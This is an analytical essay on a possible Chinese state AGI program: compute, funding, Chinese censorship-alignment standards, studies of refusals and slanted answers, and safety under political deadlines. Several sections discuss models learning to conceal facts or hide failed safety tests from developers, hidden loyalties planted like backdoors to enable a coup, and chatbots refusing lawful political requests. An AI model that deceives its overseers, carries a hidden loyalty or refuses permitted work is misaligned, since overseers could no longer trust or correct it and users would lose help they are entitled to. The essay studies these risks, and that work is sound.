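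Nvidia's standard rack lets any of its 72 chips communicate with any other at full speed. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers. Each rack has 64 chips, 16 racks form a group, and eight groups form a SuperPoD. Data moving between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbors, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

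The scattered chips China already has would be harder to combine because they differ in make and age, which complicates training code and makes it more likely to fail. The state could order companies to give up time on their chips, but it would do better to send new chips of one type to a single site.

China has not yet built such a site on the scale of the largest American ones. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the estimated computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

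### Electricity, money and people

Electricity would be the program's smallest problem. The closed zone in *AI 2027* eventually uses 4 gigawatts. China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, up from 216 gigawatts in 2023, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Solar panels produce only a fraction of their rated capacity on average, but even a tenth of the 2025 addition would be over 31 gigawatts. Delivering steady power to one place would be harder, though building next to a nuclear plant would help.

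Lack of money limits Chinese AI companies more than it would limit the state. Epoch AI found that in one recent year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per 950DT chip, a cluster of 165,000 would cost $3.3 billion, about 7 percent of the capital of China's third chip fund. Even with the added cost of buildings, networks and research, Beijing could afford several such clusters if someone could make the chips.

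Talent would be harder to mobilize than money. In the 1960s the state could transfer hundreds of physicists to weapons work, and they had few other employers. AI researchers can resign, join a competitor or go abroad. The state can keep them in the country by taking their passports, but it cannot easily force them to have good ideas. Schneider remarks in passing that "everyone good at Qwen quit", referring to the team behind Alibaba's AI models. If that is even roughly true, a leading laboratory can lose its best people without any state takeover.

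A national champion would keep a working team together, so it would probably lose fewer people at first than a new laboratory would. The researchers most likely to leave would be those whom officials forced to move from rival companies.

### Would the conditions for the bomb hold?

Money hardly constrained China's bomb program, and the state could afford an AGI program too. The main sacrifice would be other uses of the chips. Chips in an AGI cluster cannot run the agents and factory software that Beijing's AI+ plan calls for, so Xi would have to give up progress on one of his goals to pursue the other. Mao's government made harder choices than this during the famine, but it believed the country's survival depended on the bomb.

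The state was also the bomb's only customer. A secret AGI laboratory would make the state the only customer again, which might do more harm than good because other customers bring in revenue and find faults. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia learns from AI companies that push its chips to their limits and expose weaknesses in its software. Huawei needs the same help from as many developers as possible. The state would also lack a test of success as simple as whether a bomb explodes. Officials would have to decide for themselves what counted as AGI, and they would know less about it than the people building it.

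Planners can identify hardware bottlenecks. Epoch AI expects the main one to shift from memory toward the speed of individual chips by 2028. Research bottlenecks are much less clear. Physicists knew that enough enriched uranium would make a bomb, but nobody knows whether more computing power will be enough for AGI.

Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that mobilization can produce isolated triumphs such as the Soviet Union's Sputnik, but not the long series of innovations that an industrial revolution needs. The article counts DeepSeek among these triumphs, which is odd because DeepSeek began with private money. Still, its argument suggests that a crash program's chances depend on what AGI mainly requires. The whole-nation system is well suited to building one enormous machine, but several competing laboratories are more likely to find a series of new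 ideas.

The condition most clearly missing is proof that AGI is feasible. A visible American success could provide that proof, as in Gwern's scenario, and hint at the method. If an American laboratory reached AGI with a larger version of today's models, Chinese planners would know which of their several research routes to favor, even if the details remained secret.

The proof might be less clear than it was for the bomb, though. The Cairo Review expects no single moment comparable to the first atomic test when AI begins to improve itself, and notes that this point has no clear definition. An American company might claim AGI too early to impress investors, or a state program might hide it. Beijing could then have to decide based on disputed evidence.

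Even clear proof would show only that AGI was feasible with American resources. If AGI had taken the equivalent of ten million H100s, Huawei would need more than eleven years at its 2026 production rate to match that computing power. But a follower might not need that much. *AI 2027* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about fiftyfold a year. If the cost of training fell even a fraction as fast, China could follow with a much smaller program, as it did with the atomic bomb.

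Following the United States to AGI might not be enough. China's first atomic bomb came nineteen years after America's and was still useful as a deterrent, because having more bombs did not make the United States immune to it. But if the first AGI speeds up research on its successors, a Chinese AGI that arrived two years later might be too weak to give China the same protection.

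## What would a Chinese state AGI be trained to serve?

Anyone who builds AGI has to choose its alignment target, meaning the values, instructions or people it will serve. Beijing has not announced one for a state system. But it regulates what chatbots may tell the Chinese public, and those rules show what officials fear and what Chinese developers have learned to train into a model.

### From "core socialist values" to test scores

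The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the basic political rules. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make their services more accurate. The text does not mention the Communist Party or Xi.

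A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), turns these phrases into tests. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

| Group | Risks | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
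|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as theft of trade secrets | 5 | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | None set | 20 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | None set | 20 |

Companies use the keywords to find forbidden material. Each company needs at least 10,000 of them and has to update its list every week. The first group of risks ranges from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. The 31 risks do not include a model resisting human control, a danger Beijing addresses in other documents.

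The rules start shaping a model before it is trained. A company must check a sample from each source of data, and if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source. It must then filter the data it collects. In the recommended test, an assessor reads at least 4,000 items, and 96 percent must pass. A model that learns only from filtered text may never encounter some events. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard, notes that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

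The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples that changes how a model responds. Annotators label examples according to written safety rules, and a second person has to approve each one. Developers can also ask the model test questions, find the ones that produce forbidden answers, and train it again.

Fine-tuning also teaches the model when to refuse. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroes. A model that avoided every political subject would fail, so developers have to teach it acceptable answers as well as refusals.

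Filters catch some of what training misses. Services screen users' questions with keywords and classifiers (models that sort text into categories), and they suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. Models that run on a user's own device must also have a module that checks their answers. But a company cannot pass by adding a filter to an otherwise unrestricted model, because at least 90 percent of the model's answers in the main test must be free of all 31 risks before any filtering.

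Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also register with the CAC before launch. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a safety report of more than 100 pages and a review that typically takes two to five months. Some firms sell help with the process. One of them, BotSmart, offers "ideological alignment" tests in which BotSmart's model grades the customer's model. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

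A secret state laboratory would probably be exempt from the 2023 measures, which do not cover systems that developers keep from the public. The government may already use such systems. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk cites an October 2025 CAC guide with instructions for agencies to keep state secrets out of AI models not cleared to handle them, which implies that cleared models exist.

An AGI that could not discuss protests would be little use for advising the Politburo on unrest. The state would probably want it to have access to more information than a public chatbot does, and to be more selective about who receives it. Existing chatbots are therefore an imperfect guide to such a system, but they show how well Chinese developers can carry out political instructions. Johnson expects Beijing to bind AGI to "Party-state governance" and so shape how developers align it. He infers this from policy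 documents, which do not specify who within the Party-state would have the final say.

### What researchers have measured

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the five foreign models refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave more false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

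ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. This suggests that the rules made models more restrictive, though a single early model cannot prove it. Most of the models in the study date from 2023, so its percentages are a poor guide to the latest models.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested newer models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, with requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Each request had versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places.

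Part of this gap may come from something other than Chinese rules, such as caution about endangering a user in China. Four American models in the same experiment refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. The gap for Chinese models also shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20 when the researchers wrote the requests in Chinese, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing.

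The Chinese models also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7 percent versus 32.6 percent). They refused more than half of the requests to organize people even when the activity supported the government. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could bring people together to act.

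Chinese models may be moving from refusals to slanted answers. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials. They looked for answers that advance the Chinese government's account, such as those that call detention sites in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while such answers became more common. The generations also differed in size and design, so politics may not explain the whole change. But one would expect such a change when models must pass tests that penalize both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals.

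Some of the slant comes from the text available in Chinese. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a slanted answer, even in the two non-Chinese models that Yang and colleagues tested. Osmonbekov reported a similar difference in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, 2026).

Models from other countries also avoid political subjects. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures and found some censorship in all of them, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. China differs in that the state writes the political rules and tests companies on them.

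### User, law, Party or leader

The interests that a system might serve can conflict. When Liu and colleagues asked Kimi to help organize a lawful petition in a Canadian city, it provided a practical plan. When they changed the setting to China, it refused and directed the user to official channels. The activity was legal, so the refusal served the Party's wish to prevent people from organizing on their own, rather than the user or any evident legal requirement.

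Suppose residents of a Chinese city want to petition against a chemical plant that the local Party secretary supports. An AGI that obeyed its users would write the petition and find people to sign it. One that obeyed the law would do the same as long as the petition followed the rules. One that obeyed the Party might refuse because the local secretary wants silence, but Party leaders in Beijing may want to hear about the plant. One that obeyed a single leader would do whatever suited him, such as burying the petition to protect an ally or promoting it to bring down a rival.

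The law and the Party overlap more in China than this example suggests. The Party controls lawmaking, and the 2023 measures give some of its political restrictions legal force. But a Party official can still want something that the law does not require, such as a quiet end to a lawful petition.

The Party and its leader can also come into conflict. In the Cultural Revolution, Mao turned radicals against much of the Party's leadership, including Liu Shaoqi. An AGI loyal to Mao and one loyal to the Party's written rules could both truthfully have claimed to serve the Party, but the first would have helped Mao, while the second might have refused to act against senior officials without a proper decision by the Central Committee.

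The 2023 measures do not rank these loyalties. Developers can avoid the problem in a chatbot by training it to refuse, because refusing a question usually does little harm. An AGI that ran police databases or military supplies could not avoid it so easily, because in a struggle over who leads the country, a system that stopped working would also help one side.

### Would training in concealment teach deception?

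The first argument that political control makes a system less safe is that it may teach the system to be dishonest. Developers reward the model for hiding certain facts, and it may learn from this to hide any truth that would displease those in charge. It might later hide a failed safety test or a plan of its own.

The argument applies most to a model that has the information but is trained to give a misleading answer. This is more worrying than filtering a fact out of the training data, which leaves the model ignorant rather than deceptive, or training the model to refuse openly, which at least lets the user know that it is withholding something.

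Some evidence suggests a gap between what Chinese models can recognize and what their answers to users contain. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify political requests instead of helping with them, three of the four did not refuse, and they correctly labeled 95 percent of the simple criticism as not mobilizing anyone. Yet the Chinese models had refused 42 percent of such anti-government requests when asked for help. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that the model's written reasoning and final answer differed most on politically sensitive prompts.

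Removing the filters around a model would not necessarily close this gap. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to other models that learned from its answers. This suggests that developers had trained the censorship into the model.

So far, censorship seems to distort models' answers mainly on political subjects rather than making them unreliable about everything. Pan and Xu found a much smaller difference between Chinese and foreign models when they looked only at 30 less sensitive subjects. In Yang and colleagues' examples of politically safe images, none of the 54 answers per image was slanted.

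But neither study tested whether models hide their own mistakes from their developers, the kind of dishonesty that matters most for controlling AGI. Researchers could train two copies of one model, identical except that one also learns to conceal political facts, and compare how often each hides its mistakes. The political studies compare finished models, which differ in many other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of training a model to conceal facts.

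A state laboratory could try to reduce the danger by training its AGI to be candid with cleared officials and guarded with everyone else. Human officials work this way, and developers could ask the system about its behavior. But the system's honesty would then depend on who was asking, and its developers would have to be sure that it had recognized them as cleared.

### What would the leaders hear?

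Political control could also deprive the rulers of bad news. An authoritarian government can learn from criticism which policies are failing and which officials are corrupt, and this is one reason Chinese censors have let some of it through. Liu and colleagues argue that the government loses this information when a model refuses even harmless criticism. A company has little reason to make its model refuse only what is forbidden, because regulators are more likely to punish a forbidden answer than an overcautious one. The standard's limit on unnecessary refusals is meant to correct this, but a company can meet it with bland answers.

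The effect would be worse in a system that advised the leadership. If its trainers feared for their careers, they might reward reports that a favored project was on schedule. Leaders would then base decisions on advice from an AGI that had learned to reassure them, and might trust it more than they would trust a nervous official.

The Party has long dealt with this problem by keeping one version of the news for the public and another for itself. Xinhua, the state news agency, writes confidential reports for senior officials on matters it does not publish. An internal AGI could serve the same purpose, and its trainers could allow it to be blunt. This answers the objection about information only if the leaders really want bluntness and the trainers believe that they do. None of the censorship studies tested advice to officials, so they provide no evidence for or against either view.

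### Could a loyal AGI help someone seize power?

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, clerks can lose a file, and generals can change sides. An AGI that could do much of these people's work would weaken this check on rulers' power, because it would do what it was trained to do. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controls such a system could seize power at home, and their warning applies to a Chinese program at least as much as to an American one.

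An AGI that perfectly obeyed one person would be fully aligned by some definitions, and would also be the ideal tool for a coup. Unlike the danger of losing control, this danger grows as the system becomes more obedient. The person need not be the head of state. A laboratory director or security chief who controlled the training could secretly make the system loyal to himself.

The standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger, and to repair any they find. This requirement is presumably meant to stop outside attackers. A hidden loyalty, which the standard doesn't mention, could work the same way, but the people inspecting the model might be the ones who put it there.

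Chatbots offer only an indirect test. Liu and colleagues compared 58 requests for help with acts a would-be dictator might attempt, such as rigging an election or staging a military coup, with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. Relative to American models, Chinese models had a refusal rate 18 percentage points higher on the political requests than on the others. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two equal groups produced a difference at least as large. The result therefore provides no evidence that Chinese models are more willing to help would-be dictators.

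The experiment provides little evidence about a state system, however, because the requests came from an unknown user. An AGI built for the government would have to accept some orders from people with real authority, including orders to arrest people or move troops. Making it refuse when those same people exceed their powers would be harder, and a state that recognizes no authority above the Party would have difficulty defining where those powers end.

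The rest of the Politburo would also have reason to worry, because they would lose whatever influence they have left if Xi alone could command the AGI. They could demand that several people approve any important order, as some states require for nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether they would dare to ask.

### Fear of rivals as a reason for caution

The opposite argument is that the Party's fear for its own power would make it stricter about controlling AGI. It has never tolerated an independent army, church or labor union for long, and it would have good reason to treat an uncontrollable machine as a rival. Xi's demand in July 2026 that AI remain under human control fits this view. A leader who thinks AGI could threaten his rule has a reason to test it thoroughly, limit what it can access and keep a way to shut it down, even if he does not care about humanity as a whole.

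China also has some of the administrative procedures needed for strict control. Companies already have to test models before release, test them again after major updates and explain their training data to inspectors. Officials could add tests for dangerous behavior to this process. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies accept review before launch as a condition of doing business, while much of the safety testing called for in the West is voluntary.

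The tests would need to change a great deal. A list of forbidden words can stop a chatbot from naming a banned book, but it does little to stop an AI agent from moving money or breaking into a computer. After talking to AI researchers in China, Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk got the impression that they make their models only as safe as the law requires, because they have too little computing power to do more.

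The studies of censorship cast some doubt on how precise this control is. Few subjects matter more to the Party than political speech, and developers have had years to work on it, yet their models refuse many requests to support the government along with requests to oppose it. Such overcaution does little harm in a chatbot. But it suggests that Chinese developers can make a model avoid a subject more easily than they can teach it what the Party wants, and controlling an AGI would require the latter.

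The Party's fear of rivals would also make it cautious about an AGI that might disobey, but could make it reckless if it thought Washington was about to build one first. If China launched a crash program in response to an American one, its fear of losing that race would already be at its height when the program began. Tests on models cannot show how the Party's leaders would weigh the two fears.

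Xi's demand also does not specify which humans should be in control, so an AGI that obeyed only him would fully satisfy it. Strict political control might therefore lower the risk that people lose control of AGI while raising the risk that a few people use it to rule without limits. The two arguments about regime security mostly concern different dangers, so both could be right.

### The same choice in Washington

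An American state program would also have to decide whom its system obeys. The system could answer to the president, the agency that runs it, Congress or the law. A program that grew out of the Super Intelligence Force might report to the president, like the Force itself. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of locking in a bad regime or bad values higher under a US national project than under private development.

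If a US president who had lost an election ordered an AGI to help him stay in office, a system that obeyed the president would comply and one that obeyed the law would refuse. But his lawyers might claim that the order was legal and a court might disagree, so the designers would have to decide in advance whose reading of the law the system would follow. No institution in China could demand a say in that decision against the Party's wishes. American courts and legislators could, but only if they knew the decision was being made, and a secret program might leave it to a handful of officials.

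## How does safety fare in Chinese state programs with political deadlines?

A Chinese AGI program launched in response to an American one would face time pressure even if Beijing set no deadline, because its purpose would be to keep the Americans from getting too far ahead. China's safety record on urgent projects is mixed. Officials have rushed bridges, railways and nuclear tests, but they have also stopped work for months when they saw a danger.

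### Why officials rush

Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion and often spend only a few years in a post. They can more easily show a superior a new bridge than an accident they prevented. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. In 2012 the political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no such effect among the Party's top few hundred officials, for whom connections mattered more. But an official who relies on a patron also has reason to produce visible successes for him.

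A "gift project" (*xianli gongcheng*, 献礼工程) is one that officials plan to complete in time for a political occasion, such as the anniversary of the founding of the People's Republic on 1 October or of the Party on 1 July. These dates are unrelated to how long the work takes to do safely.

Suppose a site manager finds a flaw with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and reporting it would mean missing the anniversary deadline. If a disaster would hurt his career ten times as much as a missed deadline, keeping quiet does half as much expected harm to his career as reporting (0.05 × 10 = 0.5, compared with 1). Punishing him more harshly for disasters would make him more likely to report the flaw, but it would also give anyone who had already kept quiet a stronger reason to hide the evidence.

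Even if he reports the flaw, his superiors face the same choice about whether to pass it on. Some bad news never gets into the records. National safety regulators summoned two large state construction companies after a road collapse that killed 52 people and a partial bridge collapse, and cited falsification as well as negligence, according to StratNews Global's *China Pulls Up State-Owned Construction Giants For Safety Failures*.

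### A live warhead over China

On 27 October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across 894 kilometers of its own territory. About nine minutes later the warhead exploded as planned, 569 meters above its target at Lop Nur, according to Our China Story's *China's first nuclear-armed missile successfully detonated*. The leadership had told the program to be ready for such a test by the last quarter of that year.

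Zhou Enlai's Central Special Committee decided on 11 March to hold the test on Chinese soil. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, explains that China could not fire the missile over the open Pacific, as the United States had done. Chinese leaders also felt they had little time because they feared an American or Soviet attack, and enemy fighters could easily have shot down the bombers that then carried China's nuclear weapons.

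At the end of the meeting, Zhou admitted that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. Nobody clapped, according to a Chinese history that Kulacki quotes. On the morning of the launch, Zhou phoned the site and told the crew to launch safely and on time, according to the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2019). Seven men stayed in the underground control room while everyone else withdrew.

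Kulacki shows that the committee made its decision before the Cultural Revolution began, which contradicts a popular story that blames the test on Red Guards, the movement's young radicals. Kulacki also shows that program leaders feared Red Guards would delay the test by seizing the train that carried the warheads. The test is a poor example of bad news failing to reach the top, because Zhou knew the danger and accepted it since he thought waiting was dangerous too.

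Because the test succeeded, there was no accident to investigate, and official histories celebrate it. But one success shows little about the risk, since even a test with a one in ten chance of disaster would usually succeed.

The hydrogen bomb also had a deadline, but its designers took more precautions. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Hui Zhang, 2024) describes how they planned a full-scale test for 1 October 1967, then moved it up to 1 July because they thought France might test first. They were ready by 17 June. Six months earlier, they had tested the principle in a deliberately weakened bomb. They covered the ground around the tower with crushed stone and concrete, hoping to reduce fallout by about two thirds. The weakened bomb yielded 122 kilotons, above the design figure of about 100.

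Leaders could also be flexible about the exact day. In *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), Zhou proposed letting the commanders at Lop Nur choose a time for the first atomic test between 15 and 20 October, depending on the weather.

China's nuclear weapons program gave less protection to people with less power. Tong Zhao writes in *The Bomb is Back* (2026) that it never told soldiers supporting the test site about radiation risks, probably to preserve secrecy. The harm to people living nearby is uncertain. A Japanese researcher estimated that fallout killed at least 190,000 people, but Hui Zhang's research, which Zhao reviews, indicates that this figure is probably much too high because the largest bombs exploded far above the ground. The program also had at least one close call. In *Recalling the H-Bomb that Almost Backfired*, a test pilot told Bergin that in 1971 he had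 to return to base with a live hydrogen bomb he was supposed to drop.

### The bridge at Fenghuang

On 13 August 2007 a new stone bridge in Fenghuang, Hunan province, collapsed while workers were removing its scaffolding, killing 64 people and injuring 22. The bridge was due to open at the end of that month, according to China Daily's *Death toll rises to 36 in bridge collapse* (2007). Local officials had planned it as a gift for their prefecture's 50th anniversary in September.

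State investigators found that the masonry in the main arch was poor and the order of construction was wrong. The company in charge, they found, had planned the work backward from the completion date and had told inspectors not to go up on the bridge. Bridge Forum's *Bridge Failure Database* also attributes the failure to the rush to finish, but it relies on an early news report of only 29 deaths.

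The deadline probably contributed to the collapse, though corruption makes it hard to tell how much. Shine reports prison sentences for some 20 officials and contractors, including 19 years for the head of the prefecture's road administration. A builder who uses bad stone to save money will build a weak bridge even without a deadline. But the deadline helps explain why managers kept the inspectors away instead of repairing the arch.

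Officials then tried to control the news. The Party's Central Propaganda Department banned independent reporting, and a group in plain clothes assaulted five reporters, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2007). The effort failed. KHL's *64 killed in bridge collapse* (2008) reports that President Hu Jintao called for a swift investigation and severe punishment.

### The collision near Wenzhou

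High-speed rail was a national prestige project. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) compares its status to that of the crewed space program. On 23 July 2011, lightning disabled a train near Wenzhou, and another train hit it from behind, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

A fuse had failed in a signal control unit called the LKD2-T1, and the failure apparently stopped the system from detecting the train on the track. A signal then showed green instead of red. A station technician noticed three other faulty signals but missed this one, according to Railway Gazette. Railway engineers normally design signals to turn red when something breaks, so a single failed fuse should not have caused this.

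The State Council's investigators blamed serious design flaws in the control unit and poor safety procedures and emergency response (Han, 2012). They held 54 people responsible, including Liu Zhijun, whom the leadership had removed as railway minister that February over corruption. They also faulted the ministry for failing to disclose information the public wanted (Beijing Review, 2011).

Railway officials caused outrage by burying wreckage soon after the Wenzhou train crash. Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*, reports that, according to the investigators, the officials were following past practice and stopped before burying any vital evidence. The investigators published their report more than a month after the legal deadline, with little explanation.

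The evidence doesn't show that any particular deadline caused the crash. The line had been open since 2009, and the investigators' criticism of how the ministry bought and managed equipment suggests longstanding carelessness. The clearest gift project on the railways was a different line, from Beijing to Shanghai, which opened on 30 June 2011, the day before the Party's 90th anniversary. It had several power failures in its first weeks but no deadly accident.

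Beijing had begun to slow the trains before the crash. In April the new minister announced that the top speed would fall from 350 to 300 kilometers an hour, largely because of fears that corruption had made the lines less safe (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). But nobody had noticed a faulty signal, which lower speeds could not fix. After the crash the State Council lowered speeds again, and the ministry halted railway construction and recalled the flawed equipment.

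### When Beijing waited

On 11 March 2011, four months before the Wenzhou crash, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused three reactors at Fukushima to melt down. Five days later, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear power stations and ordered safety checks at existing ones. China had the world's largest reactor construction program, and state companies and provinces were eager to build more.

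Beijing resumed approving reactors in October 2012, after adopting a nuclear safety plan. It set stricter standards for new reactors and limited them to the coast until at least 2015. It also set a target of 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, well below the 70 or more that planners had discussed before the accident, and China reached about 50.

The halt stopped new approvals, but work largely continued on the more than two dozen reactors already under construction. The State Council's own research office had warned in January 2011 that the industry was expanding too fast for its suppliers and for the small nuclear safety regulator, but the government did not act until the whole world had watched reactor buildings explode.

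The second counterexample involved a much shorter delay. Three Chinese astronauts were due to return from their space station in the Shenzhou-20 spacecraft on 5 November 2025. That day the China Manned Space Agency postponed their return because it suspected space debris had hit the craft. Engineers found tiny cracks in a window of the return capsule and judged the capsule unsafe for the crew.

The astronauts landed on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, which had just brought their replacements. This left the replacements without a safe way home until the agency launched an uncrewed Shenzhou-22 on 25 November. The agency could launch quickly because it keeps the next rocket and spacecraft ready for emergencies. It protected one crew by accepting a temporary risk to another, but it reported the problem publicly and delayed a planned return for safety.

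### What separates the cases

| Case | What waiting seemed to cost | Check from outside the project | Warning before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test, 1966 | Exposure to nuclear attack | None | Leaders discussed the danger openly |
| Fenghuang bridge | A missed anniversary | Inspectors, whom managers kept away | Flaws in the stonework |
| Wenzhou railway | Slower expansion | Little, since the ministry regulated itself | A signal flaw that went unnoticed |
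| Nuclear approvals | Slower growth in power supply | A small regulator | A foreign accident on live television |
| Shenzhou-20 | Nine days | None known | Cracks in a window |

An independent regulator may help, but it does not explain the pattern. The space agency made a cautious decision about its own spacecraft, while the Fenghuang managers could tell inspectors to stay away. The railway ministry is the best evidence for separating builders from inspectors. It built the lines, ran the trains and oversaw their safety until Beijing broke it up in 2013 and created a separate railway regulator.

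Public visibility seems to have mattered more after accidents than before them. In 2024, a flood washed away part of a highway bridge in Shaanxi province, leaving 62 people dead or missing. *43 officials, 5 entities penalized for bridge collapse* (Li, 2025) reports the punishments that followed. When the Hongqi bridge in Sichuan collapsed in November 2025 without killing anyone, the official response was much quieter. Wang (2025), in *No casualties no problem*, suspects that officials wanted to protect a prestigious dam project and its builders. The comparison does not prove his suspicion, because a government has good reason to respond more strongly when people die, although an accident without victims can reveal just as serious a flaw.

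The prospect of blame can make leaders more cautious, but it doesn't always stop them from taking risks. Xi had a reason for caution because the deaths of three famous astronauts would have embarrassed him. Zhou knew he would be responsible if the 1966 nuclear test caused an accident, and he still approved it.

The best explanation is that programs stop for safety when someone with the power to stop them sees clear evidence of danger and thinks a delay is acceptable. Both conditions held after Fukushima and for Shenzhou-20. Zhou had the evidence but thought a delay was unacceptable. A late bridge at Fenghuang would have done the country little harm, but the people who knew about its flaws had the most to lose from a delay.

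Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since they leave out accidents that officials hid and delays that nobody noticed. The problem also occurs outside China. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers then had to answer questions at a televised public inquiry, and it is hard to imagine the managers of a secret Chinese program having to do the same.

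### From chatbots to an AGI program

Beijing has already held back AI once while China was behind. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. It released the chatbot to the public only at the end of August, after the Cyberspace Administration had finished its rules and approved it. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate takes this as a sign that Beijing is willing to slow AI down to preserve control and social stability. He also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promising that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

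The delay shows that Beijing can make a strategic industry wait, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would handle dangerous AI. The rules mainly controlled political content, a danger officials understood well and already had a regulator to police. They delayed only the public release, so Baidu could keep training better models in the meantime. A crash program might be most dangerous during training and secret internal use, before there was any product to license.

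In a secret and urgent AGI program, leaders would worry about the consequences of delay, as they did with the 1966 test. If they had started the program because they feared an American AGI, they could see each month of safety testing as helping the United States get ahead. Rumors of American progress could also bring deadlines forward, as the guess about France did for the hydrogen bomb.

Evidence that an AI model is dangerous would probably be harder to interpret than a crack in a window. A model might deceive its testers once in a thousand trials, and its developers could reasonably disagree about whether this was a warning or a fault in the test. A director with a deadline would have a strong reason to prefer the second explanation. If nobody had been hurt, he could hide the incident much more easily than officials could hide a collapsed bridge.

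Secrecy could also keep warnings from reaching other parts of the government. Zhao gives the example of the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, who confidently told a conference in 2019 that launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack would be incompatible with China's no-first-use policy. He apparently did not know that China was pursuing the ability to launch on warning. Diplomats who knew as little about an AGI program could not give Washington reliable assurances in a crisis.

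Some features of the bomb program would help make an AGI program safer. The bomb scientists could report directly to a committee of the country's most powerful officials, so a serious warning could reach them quickly. The scientists also tested a weaker hydrogen bomb before the full-strength one. An AGI program could test smaller models first, but its developers would have less reason to trust the results, because a larger model may have abilities that the smaller one lacked.

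It could also copy the space agency by preparing an alternative in advance. If ministries and the military could fall back on an older, better-understood model, stopping a suspicious new one would disrupt their work less. But the laboratory would have to reserve chips to run the older model, and if chips were scarce, the program's managers would be tempted to use them for training.

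## What influence would Chinese AI safety researchers have?

Chinese AI safety researchers help write the rules for AI and test finished models, but companies and officials decide what to build and when to stop. A crash program would need people who understand how AI systems can go wrong, so it might give these researchers more power. It might instead take away much of the freedom that makes their warnings useful.

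### Who they are and what they can decide

Most of these researchers work at universities, state-backed institutes or companies. The best-known organizations differ a good deal in what they can decide:

| Organization | What it is | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 | National committee for cybersecurity standards | The content of its standards, under the CAC's guidance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that builds models and studies their safety | How to train and release its own models |
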